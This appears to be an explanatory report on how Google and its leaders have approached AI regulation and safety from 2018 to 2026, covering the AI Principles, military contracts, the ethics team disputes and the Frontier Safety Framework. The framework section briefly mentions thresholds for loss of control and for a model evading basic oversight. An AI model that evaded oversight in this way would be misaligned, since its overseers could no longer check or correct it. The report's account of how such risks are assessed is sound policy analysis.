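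On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2025, Jeff Dean placed himself between those who expect AI to overwhelm humanity and those who see nothing to worry about. In his view, both camps treat the outcome as something that will simply happen to people, whereas he thought people could steer AI toward uses such as education and health care. He and other computer scientists had argued for this in the 2024 paper *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*. Dean's answer works for choices about where to use AI, but it is less helpful in the harder case where a system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

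### Pichai's position from 2020 to 2026

Pichai made his first major appeal for regulation in the Financial Times on January 20, 2020. He wrote that there was "no question in my mind" that AI needed regulation, and that the only question was how. He wanted rules that weighed potential harms against social benefits, and suggested building on existing law, such as Europe's data protection rules.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. Asked about it on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*, Pichai said he might not agree with every detail but that the spirit of the letter was "worth being out there". When one of the hosts said he could email his engineers and tell them to take a break, Pichai replied that others would carry on, and that there was "no way to do this effectively without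 getting governments involved". Asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity, he gave no figure but accepted that it was possible.

In April he told the CBS program *60 Minutes* that AI could be very harmful if people deployed it wrongly, that nobody had all the answers yet, and that this kept him up at night. In another Financial Times article in May, he wrote that AI was too important not to regulate, and "too important not to regulate well".

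Pichai made his most quoted remark on catastrophe in June 2025, about 45 minutes into his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman put his own "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys human civilization, at about 10% and asked for Pichai's. Pichai again gave no number. He said that organizing all of humanity around one goal is very hard, but argued that if p(doom) were really high, everyone would at some point unite to prevent the disaster, so the danger has a "self-modulating aspect".

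The press then quoted him as saying that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", and those words appear in the transcript of the full exchange. However, the episode opens with a clip of the same answer, and the transcript of that clip has "but that doesn't mean I think" before those words, which, read literally, reverses the meaning.

The literal reading makes little sense. Pichai had just said that he was optimistic, so he had no reason to deny thinking the risk was high. He then said that he nevertheless had "a lot of faith in humanity", which makes sense only if he had just admitted there was danger. Most likely he began to say "that doesn't mean", broke off, and started again with "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high". If so, the transcript of the full exchange omits the false start. According to the podcast, its transcripts may contain errors, so the recording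 is more reliable than either version.

The press quotation is therefore probably accurate but incomplete. Pichai seems to have meant by "underlying" risk the danger if people did nothing, and he expected them to act. His expectation depends on people recognizing the threat in time. He had compared AI to climate change on *Hard Fork*, as a problem that affects everyone and so brings people together. But decades of slow progress on climate change suggest that shared danger does not reliably lead to quick action.

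### The rules Google would accept

Walker has provided most of the detail behind Google's general support for regulation. In June 2024 he published seven principles for AI rules. He wrote that lawmakers should judge what AI systems produce rather than micromanage how developers build them, and should fill gaps in existing law before writing new codes. He also preferred to leave enforcement to the agencies that already oversee banks, medicine and other fields, with a technical body advising them. Google had made the same case to the US Commerce Department a year earlier, when OpenAI's Sam Altman was proposing a new agency to license powerful models.

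Existing agencies know their own industries, so a bank regulator can judge an AI system that grants loans better than a new AI office could. But dangers that arise in the model itself, such as help with making a biological weapon, do not belong to any one industry. If regulation is left to existing agencies, it is unclear who could stop a developer from releasing such a model.

Google has opposed separate state laws on frontier models. In March 2025 it urged the Trump administration to override what it called a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules with a national framework. It also argued that developers often cannot see how customers use their models and so should not be responsible for customers' misuse. In 2024 Google and other companies opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Governor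 Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

A national standard has advantages, because a developer releases the same model in every state and conflicting duties would be costly. But if Congress overrode state laws without first agreeing on strong federal ones, developers would have fewer obligations than under either the state laws or strong federal laws.

Google said in July 2025 that it would sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Meta had refused to sign. The code helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Walker, who announced the decision, warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI. He objected to departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals, and disclosure requirements that might expose trade secrets.

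From October 2023, Manyika co-chaired the United Nations advisory body on AI with Carme Artigas, then a Spanish minister responsible for AI. Its members served in a personal capacity. The body's final report, in September 2024, proposed an international scientific panel, regular talks between governments, and a fund to help poorer countries use AI. It did not recommend creating an international agency with enforcement powers at that stage. The UN General Assembly set up the panel and the talks in August 2025.

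Manyika has also been more direct about extinction than most of his colleagues. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis signed too, but Pichai did not. Manyika told Bloomberg in an interview that the dangers "have always been real" and that any existential risk deserved to be taken seriously (Kanchwala, *We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate*, October 2026). He added that "capability development should not outrun our ability to manage risks and complexities", but did not say how anyone would know that it had, or what Google would then do. He was less worried about jobs. He noted that some people had predicted two years earlier that half of all jobs would be lost within two years, and he expected most work to change, not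 disappear.

### Commitments to the White House

Google has made its main safety promises to the US government voluntarily. In July 2023 it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in making commitments to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers including biological and cyber threats. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), report publicly on what their systems could and could not do, and develop ways of marking AI-made content. The administration presented the commitments as a step toward legislation.

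In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. Google DeepMind's agreement let the government examine Google's models itself and rely less on the company's reports, but it did not create a licensing system.

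Pichai signed a broader document on September 29, 2026, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, sets out its four main practices:

- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check whether they meet safety requirements, and block cyberattacks
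- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an external auditor to verify that the controls work
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team, read the auditor's reports and follow up on problems.

Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls of large corporations. "We have to make sure we are addressing the risks", he said, according to IANS's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "all self-regulating". It creates no regulator and no standards enforceable in court. Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely.

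The accord lacks the legal force of the financial controls in Pichai's comparison. Those controls work partly because US law requires listed companies to have them and executives who certify false accounts can go to prison. Under the accord, a company that ignored its auditor would risk only embarrassment.

The fourth practice was also awkward for Alphabet because its board had opposed a shareholder proposal at that year's annual meeting that called for formal committee oversight of AI. The Risk and Compliance Committee could oversee AI, but it would need a stronger mandate to do so than it has now.

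### Slowing down

Amodei reopened the debate about the pace of AI development on September 12, 2026, with an essay calling for oversight of frontier development. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Altman agreed within hours and that Hassabis and Musk backed its general direction. In a second part, published on November 30, Amodei suggested that Congress consider independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. The same day, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

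Hassabis spoke for Google DeepMind and asked for less. He endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". VandeHei and Allen describe all three laboratories as begging for limits, but they quote no request from Google for a pause, a cap on capability or a government veto, and they do not quote Pichai or Koray Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis no longer manages the laboratory, so his endorsement does not commit Google to a slower schedule.

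Google's position has changed little since Pichai's answer on *Hard Fork*. The company still argues that a developer that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and that only governments can make everyone stop. This describes the problem fairly, but Google could still press governments for a specific mechanism, as Anthropic now does.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics have long suspected that large AI companies talk about danger to get rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Hassabis, Altman and Amodei of this in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google Brain, said some large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that the discussion about governing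 superintelligence had to begin before it arrived. In the latest debate, David Sacks, a Trump adviser, renewed the charge of "regulatory capture", but against Amodei's plan, not Google.

Other critics complain that Google supports regulation in general but resists specific rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, reported in 2023 that Google and Microsoft had worked to keep the strictest duties in the EU's AI Act from applying to the makers of general-purpose models. Walker responds to such criticism by arguing that badly designed rules would hold back useful products without making people safer.

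Google's record fits the second complaint better. A company seeking to shut out small rivals would want the law to require costly licenses and audits, but Google argued against a new AI regulator in 2023, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and asked Washington to override state rules in 2025. Its objections to particular rules may still be right. Academics with no stake in Google's profits also opposed SB 1047, for instance.

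## What limits did Google set on its own AI work, and did they last?

Google ruled out AI for weapons in 2018 and kept that ban for less than seven years. In 2019 it appointed an outside council to advise it on ethics, but the council lasted only about ten days. Its most detailed current rules deal with dangerous capabilities in its models.

### Project Maven and the four bans

In 2017 Google took a contract on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program to analyze drone footage with AI. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. But the analysis was part of the military's targeting work, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

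More than 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. They asked Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. Gizmodo counted about a dozen resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, put the number in the dozens. On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired the next year.

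Six days later Pichai published the AI Principles. The text, which Google also issued as a booklet, Google's *AI Principles*, has seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. It also lists four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks)
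- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose goes against widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The protesters had asked for more. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*. Under the seventh objective, Google would also consider whether it was supplying a general-purpose tool or building a custom one, a distinction that became important in 2026.

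Only Google could enforce the principles. In December 2018 Kent Walker described a review process in which a responsible innovation team made the first assessment and a council of senior executives decided the hardest cases. Nobody outside the company could bring a case or appeal a decision.

The principles affected some early decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway. That December it said it would not yet sell general-purpose facial recognition.

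### An outside council that never met

Walker announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. In Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, he gave facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as examples of issues the council would consider. The council was to meet four times a year and write reports on Google's projects, but it could not stop any of them.

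ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* lists the board's eight members: Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, a specialist in machine translation; Luciano Floridi, a philosopher; Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher; William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company; and Kay Coles James, then president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

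Two of the appointments drew objections. Gibbens's company developed autonomous systems for the defense industry, and MIT Technology Review called her appointment contentious so soon after the Maven protest. James's appointment provoked more anger. Thousands of employees signed an open letter that called for her removal and described her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Acquisti resigned from the board.

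Google closed the council on April 4, before its first meeting. It said the group could not work as intended and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. A council meant to reflect a range of views needed some conservatives, but Google had chosen one whose positions many employees saw as hostile to their colleagues. Google closed the council instead of changing its membership, so it also lost the advice of the five remaining members, who had drawn few objections.

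### Gebru, Mitchell and the language model paper

Google also employed some of its critics. Margaret Mitchell had founded the ethical AI team and led it with Timnit Gebru. They could not block a product, but they could publish research on its dangers. In December 2020, a dispute over Gebru's paper tested their freedom to publish.

The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Mitchell and others, argued that training ever larger language models used a great deal of energy, while the people most exposed to climate change were the least likely to benefit. They also warned that text collected from the internet over-represents some groups and repeats their prejudices, and that these collections had become too large for anyone to document or check. They wrote that a model produces fluent text from statistical patterns, so readers may credit it with understanding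 it lacks, which makes it useful for spreading falsehoods. They recommended that developers weigh these drawbacks first and choose their training data carefully instead of collecting everything available.

Jeff Dean told staff that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks. He said it ignored later work on making models more efficient and less biased. By his account, Gebru set conditions for staying, including the names of everyone who had reviewed the paper. Google would not meet those conditions and accepted her decision to resign.

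Gebru said she had not resigned. She had offered to discuss a departure date after her vacation if Google refused her conditions, but the company ended her employment immediately. Her managers cited an email to an internal group in which she had urged colleagues to stop working on diversity documents because they changed nothing.

In both accounts, Gebru threatened to leave and Google chose when she left, so her departure was closer to a dismissal than Dean's wording suggested. The academic complaint is harder to judge, since a paper can overlook relevant research and still make a good case. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google Brain researcher, said reviewers had checked his papers for disclosures of sensitive material, never for the quality of their literature reviews. Reuters reported later that month that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and that a manager had told researchers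 to strike a positive tone in one paper.

Pichai wrote to staff on December 9 to apologize that Gebru's departure had led some employees to question their place at Google. He promised a review of the circumstances but did not say that parting with her had been a mistake.

In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its systems after she reportedly used a program to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google dismissed her on February 19, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies several times, including by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. The same day, Dean told staff that the inquiry into Gebru's exit was over. Google did not publish the findings, but it promised new procedures for sensitive departures and said it would tie senior executives' performance reviews partly to diversity goals.

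Copying confidential files can be a good reason to dismiss someone, but within three months Google had lost both leaders of the team that studied the harms of its AI. The remaining researchers had seen that a disagreement over a paper could end with a researcher leaving the company.

### Responsible AI after 2021

The day before it fired Mitchell, Google put Marian Croak, an engineer known for her work on internet telephony, in charge of responsible AI research. She reported to Dean. Jen Gennai ran the separate responsible innovation team, which checked products against the AI Principles.

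In early 2023, when Google was rushing to answer ChatGPT, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended against releasing the Bard chatbot because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Their advice was not binding. The New York Times, citing people familiar with the process, reported that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai told the newspaper that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental release.

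In January 2024 Wired reported that Gennai had left her post and that Google was splitting up her team of about 30, which had carried out more than 500 reviews the previous year. Most of its members moved to trust and safety, the department that enforces Google's content rules. In April Pichai moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research, which Croak had led, to Google DeepMind.

Laurie Richardson, vice president for trust and safety at Google, and Helen King, vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind, now share much of this work. Both signed the foreword to Google's *Progress Report* (2026) in February. For the October release of Google's newest flagship model, the researchers Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Safety staff can find problems earlier because they have moved closer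 to the engineers. The move also means many of them now work for the laboratory whose models they assess.

### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis announced a new version of the AI Principles. It removed the list of applications that Google would not pursue and replaced the seven objectives with three broad commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

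| Ban in the 2018 text | What replaced it in 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm | Google will develop AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |
| Weapons | Nothing |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | Nothing |
| Purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Human oversight and checks to keep AI in line with international law and human rights |

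The 2018 ban on overall harm already allowed Google to weigh benefits against risks, so that change was smaller than it looks. But the weapons and surveillance bans had ruled out certain uses however large the benefits seemed, and the new text has no such rule.

Manyika and Hassabis wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that there was now global competition to lead it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". Hassabis had once obtained a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Google's rivals had already made similar changes. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to US defense agencies that November. At a staff meeting after Google's change, Walker said some of the strict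 2018 prohibitions no longer suited the more nuanced discussions Google was having, CNBC reported.

Human Rights Watch objected that an industry leader was abandoning its own red lines when the world needed responsible leadership. Mitchell told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that could kill people directly. The president of the Alphabet Workers Union complained that the company had not consulted its employees.

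Manyika and Hassabis had a reasonable case for helping democratic governments defend themselves, but it does not explain why Google had to drop its surveillance ban. The ban applied only to surveillance that violated international norms, which democracies can also violate.

### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The Information first reported the terms, and Google has not published the contract. The agreement amended an existing contract worth about $200 million, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026).

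Reporters disagree about how firm the contract's limits are. International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* describes the contract as barring domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. Nolan quotes softer wording, that the technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" those purposes. Legal experts said this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. According to both articles, Google cannot veto lawful uses.

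Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, also said that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave more protection against domestic surveillance, though OpenAI had published only part of it. Legal experts told Nolan that lawful uses could still amount to mass surveillance in practice, because US agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers and analyze it with AI.

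More than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse the deal, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google confirmed the agreement the next day. One Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures, and that many colleagues did not know about the deal because management had never clearly announced it. Alex Turner, another researcher there, said on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "Shameful". Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reported that by August several employees had said publicly that they had resigned over the agreement.

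Google did not give way to employees who protested its classified AI deal with the Pentagon. It said it was proud to be one of many companies providing AI for national security, in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reported that a spokesperson repeated the company's view that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Miller's *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (2026) reported that Walker defended the contract to staff.

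Google had reason to fear that refusing would hurt its other business with the government, whereas in 2018 it had risked losing a small contract. When Anthropic rejected similar terms, the Pentagon labeled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all accepted similar terms.

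Employees also had less influence than in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former Google engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists its employees had used to organize.

The 2018 weapons ban might not have stopped the agreement, because it covered technology whose principal purpose was to injure people, and Gemini is a general-purpose model. The surveillance ban would have given the objectors a stronger argument. Google still turns down some weapons work. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, The Next Web noted, citing Bloomberg. But Google has little chance of learning what the military does with Gemini on a classified network.

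### What binds the company now

On the day Google dropped the weapons ban, it issued the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for testing models for dangerous capabilities. The latest edition listed on its website, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is dated April 17, less than two weeks before the Pentagon agreement. The framework covers severe harm from misuse or loss of control over AI, but it does not rule out any customer or purpose.

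Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. There are thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, for cyberattacks, for harmful manipulation, and for AI that speeds up AI research. The highest threshold for AI research is a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Version 3.1 added a second set of thresholds for lesser but still significant harm, including the risk that a model evades basic oversight.

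Google tests a new frontier model against these thresholds before its first release outside the company, though it may skip the full assessment for a small trial with trusted testers. It also sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that staff know when a model is getting close. If a model reaches a critical level, Google's staff must prepare safeguards and a "safety case", an argument that the safeguards have reduced the danger to an acceptable level. Google can release the model if it accepts the argument.

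When Google assesses the risk of misuse, it may consider whether a rival's publicly available model is just as capable and less well protected, since its own release would then add little danger. This is sensible for a single decision, but if every company did this, the least careful one would set the standard for all. The safeguards also apply only to use of the model. To continue developing a dangerous model, Google must secure its weights adequately, and Google itself decides what is adequate.

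The framework leaves release decisions to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. According to Google's *Progress Report*, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. The forum is therefore part of the laboratory that builds the models, where Koray Kavukcuoglu has had the final say on major decisions since August. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers and Alphabet directors considers long-term risks but can only make recommendations. In its review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomed the new thresholds and tighter security but called the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

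At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to publish what its models could do and how it had assessed their risks. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not appeared, Fortune (2025) reported. Google published the card in mid-April, and 60 British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its promise.

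Google was more careful with Gemini 4 Argon. It started with a small group of cybersecurity testers and voluntarily gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. It also published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which follows the framework and includes tests by outside groups. Google concluded in the report that AI was automating parts of the company's AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

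The White House accord that Pichai signed in September is not legally binding, but the law now imposes some duties on Google. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model no later than its release. A late report, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is very little for Alphabet. But the California law largely lets the company decide what its framework says. Google can loosen its thresholds as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.
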